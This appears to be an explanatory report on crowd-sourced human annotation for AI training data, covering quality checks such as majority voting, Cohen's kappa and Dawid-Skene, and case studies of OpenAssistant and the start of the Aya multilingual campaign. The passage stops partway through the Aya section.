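# Crowd-sourced human annotation for AI training data: contributor quality, peer review and the labour behind it

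## What annotators do and how their work is checked

Annotation is the human work of creating, labelling, correcting, ranking or rating the examples that developers use to train and test AI models. A task can take a second or two, such as marking whether a photograph contains a dog, or far longer, such as writing a full answer to a stranger's question. Contributors annotate in open campaigns, usually without pay, while data workers do it as paid work for a platform, an outsourcing firm or an AI company. Few projects of either kind have someone available who already knows all the right answers, so most checking consists of comparing one person's judgement with another's.

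A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. After this stage, it may well continue a question with three more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers therefore use annotators' work to train it further. In instruction tuning, they train it on pairs made of a prompt (a request) and a completion (the answer the model should learn to give). They also collect preference rankings, in which a person orders several answers to one prompt from best to worst, and use them to train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Speech models similarly need recordings with transcripts, and image models need pictures with labels.

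### One prompt, four tasks

In a writing task, a contributor reads a prompt, such as "Was 1900 a leap year?", and writes the completion from scratch: "No. A year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not."

In an editing task, the annotator starts with a draft written by another person or by a model. Asked whether 1900 was a leap year, the draft might answer, "Yes, because 1900 divides by four." She has to notice the mistake, fix it and leave alone what was already good.

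In a rating task, the contributor reads one answer and, without editing it, gives it a score from 1 to 5 or a thumbs up or down. When several people vote, the campaign can compute an approval ratio, which is the share of votes that are positive.

In a ranking task, an annotator sees two answers side by side and decides which is better. Suppose both are correct, but one is a single sentence and the other adds a paragraph on why the Gregorian calendar drops three leap days every 400 years. The better answer depends on who is asking and why, so two careful annotators may well rank them differently.

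*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) sorts annotation into labelling (identifying or categorising something), evaluation (judging it) and production (making new data). Writing is production, while rating and ranking are evaluation. Editing involves both, since an editor has to judge that something is wrong before fixing it. How the work can be checked depends on the type of task. Checkers can compare labels for agreement, because two people who label the same photograph should give the same label. Written answers have to be read instead, since two people answering the same prompt will almost never produce the same words.

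### Volunteers, crowd platforms and staff

Volunteers are one of three kinds of workforce that projects use for annotation. They cost little and can bring knowledge that a company's own staff may lack, such as a rare language, but they choose what to work on and stop when they like.

A paid crowd platform splits a job into small tasks and offers each one to whoever is logged in. The best known was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon described as a pay-per-task marketplace for "microtasks". TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reports that it opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 workers, and links its closure to AI systems taking over some of its simple tasks. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Krystal Kauffman, who lived on this work for years, recalls surveys, content moderation, AI training and government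 jobs that were typically underpaid. The platform closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Closure FAQs*, 2026).

The remaining annotators are employees or contractors. A company can train them, correct them and keep them on one project for months, and it can hire doctors or lawyers when crowd workers are unsuitable. The researchers Harvey and colleagues interviewed regarded experts as the gold standard but mostly could not afford them. Much contracted annotation goes instead to low-wage workers in poorer countries.

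### Three precedents

The Galaxy Zoo website, which opened in July 2007, asked the public to classify nearly 900,000 galaxies photographed by a telescope survey, too many for astronomers to sort by eye. Visitors read a short tutorial and then had to classify more than 11 of 15 known galaxies correctly before they could start. The team kept this bar low to let in as many people as possible. *Galaxy Zoo* (Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues, 2008) reports that about 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, or some 38 for each galaxy, and that the results matched those of professional astronomers on the galaxies both had sorted. A typical volunteer classified about 30 galaxies, but a handful classified over 100,000 each.

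ImageNet, which Jia Deng and colleagues introduced in 2009, brought paid crowd workers into machine learning on a large scale. It is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Deng and colleagues gathered candidate pictures from the web and paid Mechanical Turk workers to vote on whether each one fit its category. A decade later, Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure on new photographs. Models trained on the original photographs could fail on the new ones, and Harvey and colleagues partly blamed loosely defined categories, which more votes cannot fix.

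Both projects asked people to choose from a short list. Open-ended work is harder to control. *Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010) describes a word processor that sent paragraphs to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening and proofreading. By the paper's rule of thumb, about 30 percent of the results from open-ended tasks were poor. Some workers did the least that would get them paid, such as one who corrected a single spelling mistake in a paragraph full of errors. Others did too much. One worker who was asked to reword a phrase supplied ten synonyms in a row and ruined the sentence.

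Their remedy was find-fix-verify, which gives each stage of the job to different people:

1. **Find.** Around ten workers each mark a passage that needs attention. The system keeps any passage that at least 20 percent of them marked, so two out of ten are enough.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite one passage. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only that passage.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers vote on the rewrites, which appear in random order. Nobody who wrote a fix may vote.

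Separating the first two stages stops lazy workers from choosing the easiest fault and ignoring the rest, and barring fixers from the last stage stops them from approving their own work. In the proofreading test, workers found 33 of 49 errors and the system correctly fixed 29 of those, even though 28 of the 62 corrections workers proposed were ungrammatical, so voting helped a lot. It helped much less in the shortening test, where voters caught 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites and rejected 15 sound ones. Voters also could not catch errors that none of them recognised. One text needed "GUIs" instead of "GUI", but workers who had never seen the abbreviation for "graphical user interface" did not notice the problem.

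Aya, a volunteer campaign for chatbot data in many languages, adopted find-fix-verify, a method first used in a word processor. The method is an early, strict form of peer review, in which contributors check the work of others in the same campaign.

### What a majority vote adds

The simplest way to combine several judgements is to count them. Suppose three reviewers judge a completion independently and each is right 80 percent of the time. The majority is right when all three are right, or when exactly two are, and there are three ways to choose the one who is wrong:

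0.8³ + 3 × (0.8² × 0.2) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. With five such reviewers, the figure rises to 94.2 percent. But if each of the three is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, which is worse than a single reviewer.

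The benefit of a majority vote depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently. Many people learned at school that every fourth year is a leap year but never heard about the exception for centuries. Three such reviewers will all approve the wrong answer "Yes, because 1900 divides by four", and so would thirty. If reviewers who are each right 80 percent of the time always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80 percent of the time, and every wrong verdict is unanimous.

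Real crowds probably fall somewhere in between. If one item in ten fools every reviewer, and each reviewer is right on eight in nine of the others, each reviewer is still right on 80 percent of items overall. A majority vote of three reviewers is then right on 86.9 percent, and adding more reviewers cannot raise that above 90 percent.

Galaxy Zoo volunteers made a shared error when asked which way the arms of spiral galaxies wound. Among galaxies on which more than 80 percent of the votes agreed, Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, counted 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and 17,100 clockwise ones. Chance would almost never produce a gap that wide, so either more of the spirals really wound anticlockwise or the classifications were biased. To test this, the team added mirror images to the site. A real excess would have reversed in the mirrored images, but anticlockwise still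 took 5.9 percent of the votes against 5.6 for clockwise, compared with 6.0 against 5.5 on the originals. The bias came from either human vision or the design of the page, and the team could not tell which.

Hardly any individual galaxy had the wrong label. Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, showed that volunteers almost never disagreed about a galaxy's direction. The extra anticlockwise votes would otherwise have gone to "elliptical" or "edge-on". When the arms were faint, volunteers who reported a direction were slightly more likely to choose anticlockwise, so more anticlockwise galaxies passed the vote threshold to count as spirals. A stricter threshold reduced the excess but did not remove it, even among galaxies on which every voter agreed. The excess disappeared only when a program that did not use direction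 selected the spirals. A campaign that keeps only examples above some approval ratio risks producing a skewed collection in the same way, even if each example it keeps is fine.

Collecting more labels per item does not reliably ensure accuracy either. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 Mechanical Turk workers sort 3,177 fragments of scientific abstracts into five classes such as "method" and "finding". They collected 20 labels per fragment on each of two versions of the task page and tried eight ways of combining them, the best of which reached 81.5 percent accuracy. If 20 workers had voted independently and each been right 70 percent of the time, an outright majority would have been correct on about 95 percent of the fragments. Either these workers were individually much less accurate than that or, more likely in my reading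 of such tasks, they tended to get the same fragments wrong.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 83.6 percent alone. Adding its labels to the crowd's raised the best result to 87.5 percent, because the crowd was better at recognising findings and the model was better at everything else.

### Agreement beyond chance

When nobody knows the right answers, a project can still measure how often its reviewers give the same judgement on the same item, their inter-annotator agreement. The raw percentage flatters people who approve nearly everything. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept to their own habits:

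kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers check the same 200 answers and each approves 160 of them, or 80 percent.

| | Second reviewer approves | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer approves | 135 | 25 |
| First reviewer rejects | 25 | 15 |

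The two reviewers agree on 150 answers, or 75 percent. If each had approved 80 percent of the answers at random, they would both have approved 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent and both rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent, and so agreed on 68 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. It is low because the second reviewer rejects only 15 of the 40 answers that the first rejects (bottom row of the table), and random rejection would have given 8. If each reviewer had approved half the answers, chance agreement would have been 50 percent, and the same 75 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.5.

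There is no settled threshold for an acceptable kappa, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent. Their larger complaint is that annotation teams treat agreement as proof of correctness. Agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that a measurement comes out the same when repeated, but it doesn't establish validity, meaning that the measurement is right. Two reviewers who both believe that every fourth year is a leap year can agree perfectly on a wrong verdict. Several of the ten researchers they interviewed knew this but sought high agreement anyway because outsiders expected to see it.

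A team can also test annotators by giving them the same item again some weeks later, but hardly anyone does. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, report such a test.

### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote counts careless and careful reviewers equally. Galaxy Zoo tried to correct for this by weighting its volunteers. Everyone started with a weight of 1. The program worked out a provisional classification for each galaxy, then raised the weight of people who tended to agree with it and lowered the weight of those who did not. It repeated this until the weights settled. Lintott and colleagues warned that this method favours the majority, and that people can agree on a wrong classification. Weighting made so little difference to the results for winding directions that Land and colleagues went back to unweighted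 votes.

A more refined method was already decades old. In 1979 Dawid and Skene wanted to estimate the "true response" of patients from recorded answers that did not always match, as *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts. Their method gives each annotator a whole table of error rates in place of a single weight. For every true answer, the table holds the probability that this annotator will give each possible label. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out the ideal case, a table with ones down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The procedure runs like this:

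1. Make a first guess at the right answer for every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true for the moment, and work out from them how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. Work out too how common each answer is overall.
3. Go back to the items and use the error tables to calculate afresh how probable each answer is.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

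This method can overturn a majority vote. Suppose it has estimated that 70 percent of completions in a campaign are good. Two lenient reviewers each approve 95 percent of good completions and 70 percent of bad ones, while a strict reviewer approves 90 percent of good completions and 10 percent of bad ones. The lenient reviewers approve a completion and the strict one rejects it. The chance of these votes is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.10 if the completion is good and 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.90 if it is bad. Multiplying these by the shares of good and bad completions, 0.7 and 0.3, gives 0.063 and 0.132. The completion is therefore about twice as likely to be bad as good, despite the two votes to approve it.

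The Dawid-Skene method outperforms majority voting when annotators have different patterns of error, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). The paper also describes an extension, GLAD, which estimates each item's difficulty as well as each annotator's ability. But Dawid-Skene still assumes that annotators err independently once the true answer is fixed. If most of them share a mistake, the method treats it as the true answer and then lowers its estimate of the accuracy of the few who were right.

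Some answers from outside the crowd help give the process a reliable starting point. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid-Skene to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, starting from 400 gold-standard items labelled by people.

### Attention tests

An attention test is a blunter use of known answers. The project slips in an item that anyone paying attention should get right, so a person who gets it wrong probably was not reading. In a batch of answers about leap years, the item might be a completion that says "1900 was a Tuesday in Portugal", and a reviewer who gives it five stars fails the test. Bernstein and colleagues mention a related check from earlier research, in which workers answer a question such as how many sections an article has. They cannot answer it without at least opening the article.

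Projects usually combine such tests with other signals. He and colleagues released their abstracts in four batches of 50. After each batch, a team member labelled ten abstracts by hand, and the team inspected the work of people who scored badly on those ten or disagreed most often with the majority. They paid for all the work but barred the worst performers from later batches. One version of their task page also had a time lock to prevent rushing.

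An attention test detects little besides inattention. A diligent reviewer with the wrong rule about centuries passes it easily, and so does a language model, which has become the bigger worry. *Amazon припинить приймати нових клієнтів для Mechanical Turk* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites a 2023 analysis that put the share of Mechanical Turk workers using language models to do their tasks at 33 to 46 percent. Current models are far better than those of 2023, and a test that only checks whether the text was read can no longer show that a person read it.

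### When disagreement is information

All these methods assume that each item has one right answer and that disagreement is noise. That assumption holds for the leap year example but is doubtful for the choice between the short correct answer and the long one. If 60 out of 100 reviewers prefer the short answer, a majority vote records the same result as if all 100 had, so a model trained on that result gets no information about the other 40 reviewers' preference.

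Aroyo and Welty argued in 2015 that disagreement between annotators often comes from real ambiguity in the item rather than a failing in the annotator. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of how annotators judge sexism in Arabic, traces how this idea developed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested it on natural language inference, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as more ratings were added, which should not have happened if it were only noise. Plank named this "human label variation" and argued that it affects how people collect data, train models and evaluate them. Basile and colleagues argued that evaluations should not penalise a model for departing from a single official answer when people themselves disagree.

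This work gave rise to a school called perspectivism, which has a weak and a strong form. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) defines weak perspectivism as accepting that annotators differ, and perhaps weighting them unequally, but still settling on one label per item. Strong perspectivism keeps the full spread of labels and makes it the object of study. Some evidence suggests that this spread has a structure worth keeping. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found that annotators of one dataset differed both in how often they used each label and in how often they agreed with one another, which suggests that the variation comes partly from personal habits and not only from hard items.

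Some disagreements arise because annotators misread the question. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) argues for separating such errors from real differences of interpretation, for example by asking annotators to explain their labels. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not class variation as signal or noise in advance. That seems the sensible default, since a 60–40 split between labels looks the same whatever caused it.

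Harvey and colleagues offer the most practical guide to the possible causes. They distinguish five, and each calls for a different response. Applied to the leap-year prompt, they look like this:

| Source of the problem | In the leap-year example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired reviewer approves "Yes" against the instructions | Feedback, retraining, removing careless annotators |
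| Ambiguity | The instructions never mention whether brevity counts | Clearer instructions |
| Impossibility | The prompt reads "Was it a leap year?" and the earlier messages are missing | Restoring the context or dropping the item |
| Subjectivity | One reviewer likes an explanation, another wants a bare answer | Clearer instructions or a refined set of labels |
| Identity | A language model did a ranking meant to capture human taste | Removing annotators from outside the intended group |

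They suggest two cheap ways to tell some of these apart. Giving a person the same item twice helps distinguish a settled opinion from a slip, and a "cannot be answered" button lets annotators flag impossible items. Managers who skip this step tend to read low agreement as bad work. Research by Zhang and colleagues, cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that managers rejected the work of large numbers of annotators because of low agreement and refused to pay them. Disagreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions were unclear or the items had no answer.

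## OpenAssistant: conversations written and ranked by volunteers

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that set out in 2023 to build an open counterpart to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Yannic Kilcher, who runs a popular YouTube channel on machine learning, was its public face, and LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, served as its legal entity. In the Super Data Science Podcast's *SDS 733* (2023), Kilcher recalled that outsiders lacked a good base model and, above all, the human-made data that turns such a model into an assistant. The project focused on collecting that data.

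OpenAssistant quickly collected a large set of conversations. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, from more than 13,500 volunteers. Models wrote 8,576 of the messages, which volunteers also reviewed and ranked, and people wrote the rest.

### One task at a time

Volunteers who logged in to the site received a single task rather than holding a conversation. The task could be to write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, reply as the user, label someone else's message, or rank several replies. Volunteers could choose the type of task or let the site pick one at random, weighted towards whatever was in short supply.

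The site divided conversations into single steps because volunteers leave. If two people had to finish a whole conversation together, either one dropping out would waste the other's work. Instead, the site kept whatever a person had done before losing interest, and a stranger could continue the conversation. The volunteers completed over 625,000 tasks, about 46 each on average.

The messages form what the project called a conversation tree. An opening prompt is the root, each reply is a branch, and any path down from the root reads as an ordinary conversation. The documentation page for the second release, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, shows part of a finished tree that begins with the question "Why can't we divide by 0?"

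Any such prompt first had to be chosen by lottery. Writing prompts was the most popular task, since asking a question takes a minute and answering it may take an hour of reading. To keep volunteers from writing far more prompts than they could answer, the site limited how many trees could grow at a time (to 100, in the settings that Kilcher and colleagues list) and stopped inviting new prompts in a language once 1,000 were waiting. Even so, 52,159 of the 66,497 trees in the first release consist of a single unanswered prompt.

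Three volunteers also had to review the prompt. The acceptance threshold was 0.6, so if each review counted equally, two of the three had to approve. The paper places this review after the lottery, but the second release includes a file of approved prompts still waiting to be drawn, so at least some reviews happened before the lottery.

The tree then entered its growing state, in which the site handed out tasks to extend it. The question about zero received two assistant replies. Under one of them, a volunteer playing the user complained that maths is confusing and brought up irrational numbers, and another reply addressed that point. The listed settings called for up to two assistant replies to each user message, one user message after each assistant reply, and nine messages in all, exactly enough for one prompt, two replies, two follow-ups and four further replies.

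Each of those nine messages needed three reviews, for a total of 27. The tree also contained three pairs of competing replies, and three people had to rank each pair, which adds nine rankings. A finished tree therefore took about 45 tasks, only nine of which were writing. The team changed these settings during the campaign, so real trees varied.

By November 5, 2023, when collection stopped, the trees had ended up as follows:

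| State of the tree | Number of trees |
|---|---|
| Finished and ready for export | 13,854 |
| Waiting in the prompt lottery | 44,550 |
| Prompt still under review | 4,319 |
| Still growing | 3,102 |
| Waiting for rankings | 20 |
| Stopped for low quality | 1,708 |
| Halted by a moderator | 3,089 |

The label on the last row is a little misleading, because the site could also halt a tree automatically when more than 25 people had skipped replying to a message. Some of the 3,089 may have been questions that people didn't want to answer.

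### What the labels decided

Reviewers judged a message in three ways. They marked whether it was spam, and the site automatically removed messages that several people had marked. They also flagged whether it broke a guideline, for example by containing hate speech or personal information or by being in the wrong language, and messages flagged this way went to a human moderator. Finally, they rated the message on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness.

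Only the spam and guideline labels seem to have decided whether a message stayed. The documentation of the second release includes the record of one reply, the opening of a story set in 2035, written by an early OpenAssistant model. None of its three reviewers marked it as spam or as breaching the guidelines, and the site accepted it even though their quality ratings averaged 0.416 on a scale from 0 to 1. The dataset included the ratings for others to use as they saw fit. This was sensible for a project short of reviewers, but accepted replies were not necessarily good, so users who wanted good answers had to select them themselves.

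Under the guidelines, reviewers were to put factual accuracy and helpfulness first, research the claims in a reply, and skip the task if they could not tell whether the reply was true. They were to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply and above a wrong one. They were not to judge a reply by length in itself, but were to treat superfluous detail as a fault. The writing page, however, showed a progress bar under the text box to encourage longer messages.

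### Merging three rankings into one

Three people who rank the same replies often disagree, and the project needed a single ranking for each set. It combined their rankings with a variant of ranked pairs, a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Suppose the question about zero has three replies. Reply A explains in two sentences that no number times zero gives five. Reply B makes the same point and adds a page on limits. Reply C wrongly gives the answer as infinity.

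| Ranker | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | A | C |
| Third | A | C | B |

The method turns these into a single order:

1. Take each pair of replies and count who preferred which. All three rankers put A above C. Two of three put A above B, and two of three put B above C.
2. Sort these results by strength, so that "A above C" comes first.
3. Accept them one at a time, and skip any result that would close a circle with those already accepted. Here nothing does.
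4. Pick the reply that no other reply beats, set it aside, and repeat with the rest. The order is A, B, C.

The third ranker's preference for the wrong answer over the long one has disappeared, which is what the method is for.

Step 3 matters when majorities contradict one another. If the rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the majorities form a circle: two of three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With many voters, the majorities usually differ in size, so the method drops the weakest one and keeps the rest. With three rankers and three replies, every majority in a circle is 2–1, and the winner depends on which one the program processes last. This is rare. If three people ranked three replies at random, a circle would form in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or one in eighteen, and real rankers agree more than that. Under the listed settings, there are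 at most two replies to compare, so no circle can form and the procedure amounts to a majority vote of three.

The project used the merged orders to train reward models, which are models that give a reply a score meant to predict human preference. Training takes a better and a worse reply to the same prompt and tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(score of better reply − score of worse reply)

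The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the two replies score the same, the loss is 0.69, and if the better one scores two points higher, it falls to 0.13. The loss doesn't depend on the size of the majority, so a reply that won by two votes to one counts as much in training as a unanimous favourite.

### Points and the Trollboard

The volunteers were unpaid but earned points, which raised their level on the site and counted towards daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Replying as the assistant earned more points than writing a prompt because it took more effort. Aya, the multilingual campaign that came soon after, also had a leaderboard.

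The site held back many of the points for a reply until other volunteers had marked it as genuine and ranked it highly, and its author could lose points if they marked it as spam or voted it down. This made submitting hundreds of junk replies a poor strategy, but it also meant that volunteers were rewarded for approval, even when they were wrong. A volunteer who confidently explained that every fourth year is a leap year would have collected the full reward if the reviewers had learned the same rule at school.

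Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes their messages had attracted. There were far too few moderators to read everything, so they used the list to decide where to look first. They could delete a single message or everything a user had written. Kilcher and colleagues considered the Trollboard effective, and it probably did catch vandals, since everyone dislikes their messages. But neither the points nor the Trollboard tested reviewers against answers known to be correct.

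### A test of the moderation

The team checked whether moderation had worked by running Detoxify, an open-source program that scores text for several kinds of toxicity, on 74,781 messages in English, Spanish, Russian, French and Italian. They compared the average scores of the 3,422 messages that volunteers or moderators had removed with those of the 71,359 that stayed.

| Detoxify category | Deleted messages | Retained messages |
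|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 4.625% | 0.988% |
| Obscenity | 1.965% | 0.574% |
| Threat | 0.411% | 0.102% |
| Identity attack | 0.651% | 0.121% |
| Sexually explicit | 1.39% | 0.177% |

The deleted messages scored between three and eight times as high in every row. This is decent evidence that people were more likely to delete toxic messages than others.

It is much weaker evidence about the messages that remained. If each score were the probability that a message was toxic, the deleted messages would have included about 158 toxic ones and the retained messages about 705, so moderation would have missed four out of five. That estimate is probably too harsh, because a program of this kind gives a small score to almost any harmless sentence, and these scores add up over 71,359 messages. But the averages cannot rule it out. Having a few people read a random sample of the retained messages would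 have been a better test.

The test also covers only toxicity, and Detoxify rated most deleted messages as non-toxic. Moderators also removed messages for false claims or bad grammar, and deleting a message removed every message below it. Wrong language tags were another frequent cause, according to the documentation of the second release. Detoxify also cannot show whether the retained answers were true.

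### Who wrote the conversations

A small number of heavy contributors produced a large part of the dataset. This skew is a bigger problem when volunteers write text than it was in Galaxy Zoo, where even the busiest volunteer cast only one of many votes on each galaxy. OpenAssistant included a heavy contributor's sentences as written, so a model trained on them learns to explain things the way that person does.

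Some of those sentences may not have been written by people. The guidelines forbade pasting text from ChatGPT, and the team worked to keep copied answers out, but Kilcher and colleagues warned that some users may have entered data by automated means.

The team surveyed contributors through an announcement on Discord, the chat service where the project's community met. Of the 270 people who answered, 89.1 percent were men, and the median age was 26. Among the first 226 respondents, about 94 percent were glad to have contributed, though only 59 percent agreed that the messages they had rated were of really high quality. About 40 percent had never joined a community project before. The survey was in English and reached people who were active on Discord around the time of the announcement, so its results describe the more enthusiastic volunteers. The other 13,000 or so may have included a smaller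 share of men, been older or been less happy with the project.

English and Spanish dominated the dataset's 35 languages, English because the project grew out of an English-speaking community and Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish machine learning had publicised it. In the second release, five languages (English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese and German) account for 90 percent of the messages in finished trees. Volunteers wrote 1,635 messages in Korean, of which 24 are in finished trees, and 763 in Swedish, of which only one is. The most likely explanation is that each tree required 45 tasks, including peer review, which is harder to complete in languages with few volunteers. A handful of Swedish speakers can write plenty of prompts, but three of them have to review each message and three have to rank each pair.

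### How the trained models scored

*OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!* (Kilcher, 2023) announced the data and the first full models on April 15, 2023. The claim in its title rested partly on a preference study. Visitors compared answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia, an open base model, without knowing which model wrote which. Across 7,042 comparisons, the OpenAssistant model won 48.3 percent, excluding ties.

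Despite the near draw overall, the votes differed widely between requests. The OpenAssistant model won 300 votes to 17 on a request about a ritual for summoning something. It also won easily on building a bomb and on being "a regular human", and ChatGPT tended to decline requests like these three. On one request for help with the user's own code, the OpenAssistant model lost by 214 to 27. The study therefore measured voters' preferences about refusals as much as the models' ability, and the voters were recruited through the project's own Discord server and social media. The results also can't be credited to volunteer data alone, because the team had trained the model on Alpaca as well, a set of examples that researchers had generated with an OpenAI model.

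The October 2023 version of the paper relied instead on standard benchmarks and reported consistent improvements over the base models. But on one common suite of tests, the Pythia model scored 60.28 after training on the conversations, down from 60.33.

The most striking result came from outsiders. *QLoRA* (2023) introduced a way to train large models on a single graphics card and tried it on eight instruction datasets, including OpenAssistant's. From each tree it kept only the top-ranked reply at every level, which left 9,209 examples. The resulting models were named Guanaco. GPT-4 graded each model's answers to 80 prompts against ChatGPT's, and the models also took MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. At 13 billion parameters the results were:

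| Training data | Examples | Chat score, as % of ChatGPT's | MMLU accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, top replies (Guanaco) | 9,209 | 90.4 | 46.4 |
| Alpaca, generated by a model | 51,942 | 69.4 | 47.8 |
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human preference data | 160,800 | 62.5 | 44.6 |
| FLAN v2, a collection of existing tasks | over 15 million | 47.0 | 51.4 |
| No further training | none | not tested | 46.9 |

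The smallest dataset produced the best chatbot by a wide margin but did not improve exam results, while FLAN v2 did the reverse. A dataset's fit to the task mattered more than its size. Human authorship alone does not explain Guanaco's lead, since Anthropic's data also came from crowd workers and performed badly.

The largest Guanaco model, with 65 billion parameters, reached 99.3 percent of ChatGPT's score. Human judges on Mechanical Turk also preferred it to ChatGPT, by a margin that implies it would win about 65 percent of comparisons, though GPT-4 beat it about 70 percent of the time. The version with 33 billion parameters scored 97.8 percent, and OpenAssistant's own model of that size, which the project trained on the same data with reinforcement learning, scored slightly lower at 94.9 percent, with overlapping margins of error.

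The rankers, whose work picked out the 9,209 examples, may well deserve the credit. *QLoRA* did not test what the ranking added, because it compared datasets with one another and not top-ranked replies with randomly chosen ones. The judging was also unreliable. The human raters reached a kappa of only 0.42, and they placed the smallest Guanaco model marginally above one almost five times its size. When the researchers themselves compared answers from ChatGPT and the largest Guanaco, they disagreed about many of them.

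### The end of the project

In April 2023, Stanley (2023), one of the paper's authors, listed the team's plans to expand the data, add plugins and prepare a body of text to train a language model from scratch. Willison (2023), in *4th November 2023*, summarises a video of October 24 in which Kilcher announced that the project was complete. The team considered the dataset a success because others were training on it, but could no longer justify the burden of running the servers and moderating.

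Some supporters took this badly. JuliaBonita, in *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, a thread on the project's GitHub page, accused the leaders of raising hopes of a revolution and then going silent. Someone replied on behalf of the team that the founders all had jobs, companies or other projects, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to take over.

Volunteers' contributions slowed well before the announcement. The campaign gathered its first 161,443 messages in about three months from January 16, 2023, the date of the oldest message, or some 54,000 a month. The second release, which LAION lists as the final one, contains 208,584 messages, so the remaining seven months or so added about 7,000 a month. Much of that late work went into finishing trees already begun. The number of trees grew by only 6 percent, while the messages in finished trees rose from 92,365 to 135,174.

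By then the project itself no longer trained its models only on volunteer conversations. It trained one of its later models, built on the base model Falcon, on 29,899 examples from its own data and about 58,500 from other sources, including chats that users of OpenAI's models had shared online.

More recent papers include examples of models doing each job that OpenAssistant gave to volunteers, though a few examples cannot show how common the practice is. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), which trains chat models to ask clarifying questions, a Chinese model, GLM-5.1, plays the user. *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025) used simulated replies instead of human-written ones to teach models a conversational tone. Training on a hundred examples raised one small OpenAI model's share of conversational replies from 29.4 to 90.8 percent.

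Automatic checks can also replace the rankers on some tasks. As a comparison, *Bellman Language Models* (2026) trained an open model on 207 customer-service conversations conducted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using only those in which Claude had solved the customer's problem. The trained model solved 100 of 114 test tasks. Where a program can check success, filtering by it takes less work than collecting three human rankings and is stricter. But it can't help choose between a short and a long explanation of why nobody can divide by zero.

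## Aya: how volunteers in 119 countries were recruited and organised

Cohere For AI, since renamed Cohere Labs, organised Aya, a multilingual volunteer campaign that collected its data during 2023. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes the organiser as a non-profit research lab affiliated with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Members of the lab's online community began the project in January 2023, and the lab announced it on June 5. "Aya" means "fern" in Twi, a language of Ghana, and stands for endurance.

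OpenAssistant had accepted messages in any language, but its volunteers finished few conversations outside five languages. Aya's main purpose was to cover the others. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, explain that nearly all existing instruction-tuning data was in English. Machine translation is a cheap way to produce data in other languages, but it makes mistakes. One English prompt asks, "Which is a species of fish? Bleak or Weary". Bleak is a fish, but the translation program gave the Spanish for "discouraged or tired". Even a flawless translation covers only what an English speaker thought to ask. Aya's volunteers wrote prompts about nasi lemak, a Malay rice dish, and about how Igbo people celebrate the new yam.

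### What the project released

On February 13, 2024, Cohere For AI released the Aya Dataset, which contains 204,114 pairs of prompts and completions in 65 languages. People wrote or edited every pair.

| Where the pair came from | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer wrote it from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0% |
| A volunteer edited a pair written for Aya | 43,641 | 21.4% |
| A volunteer edited a templated pair | 11,013 | 5.4% |
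| A volunteer edited a machine-translated pair | 7,757 | 3.8% |
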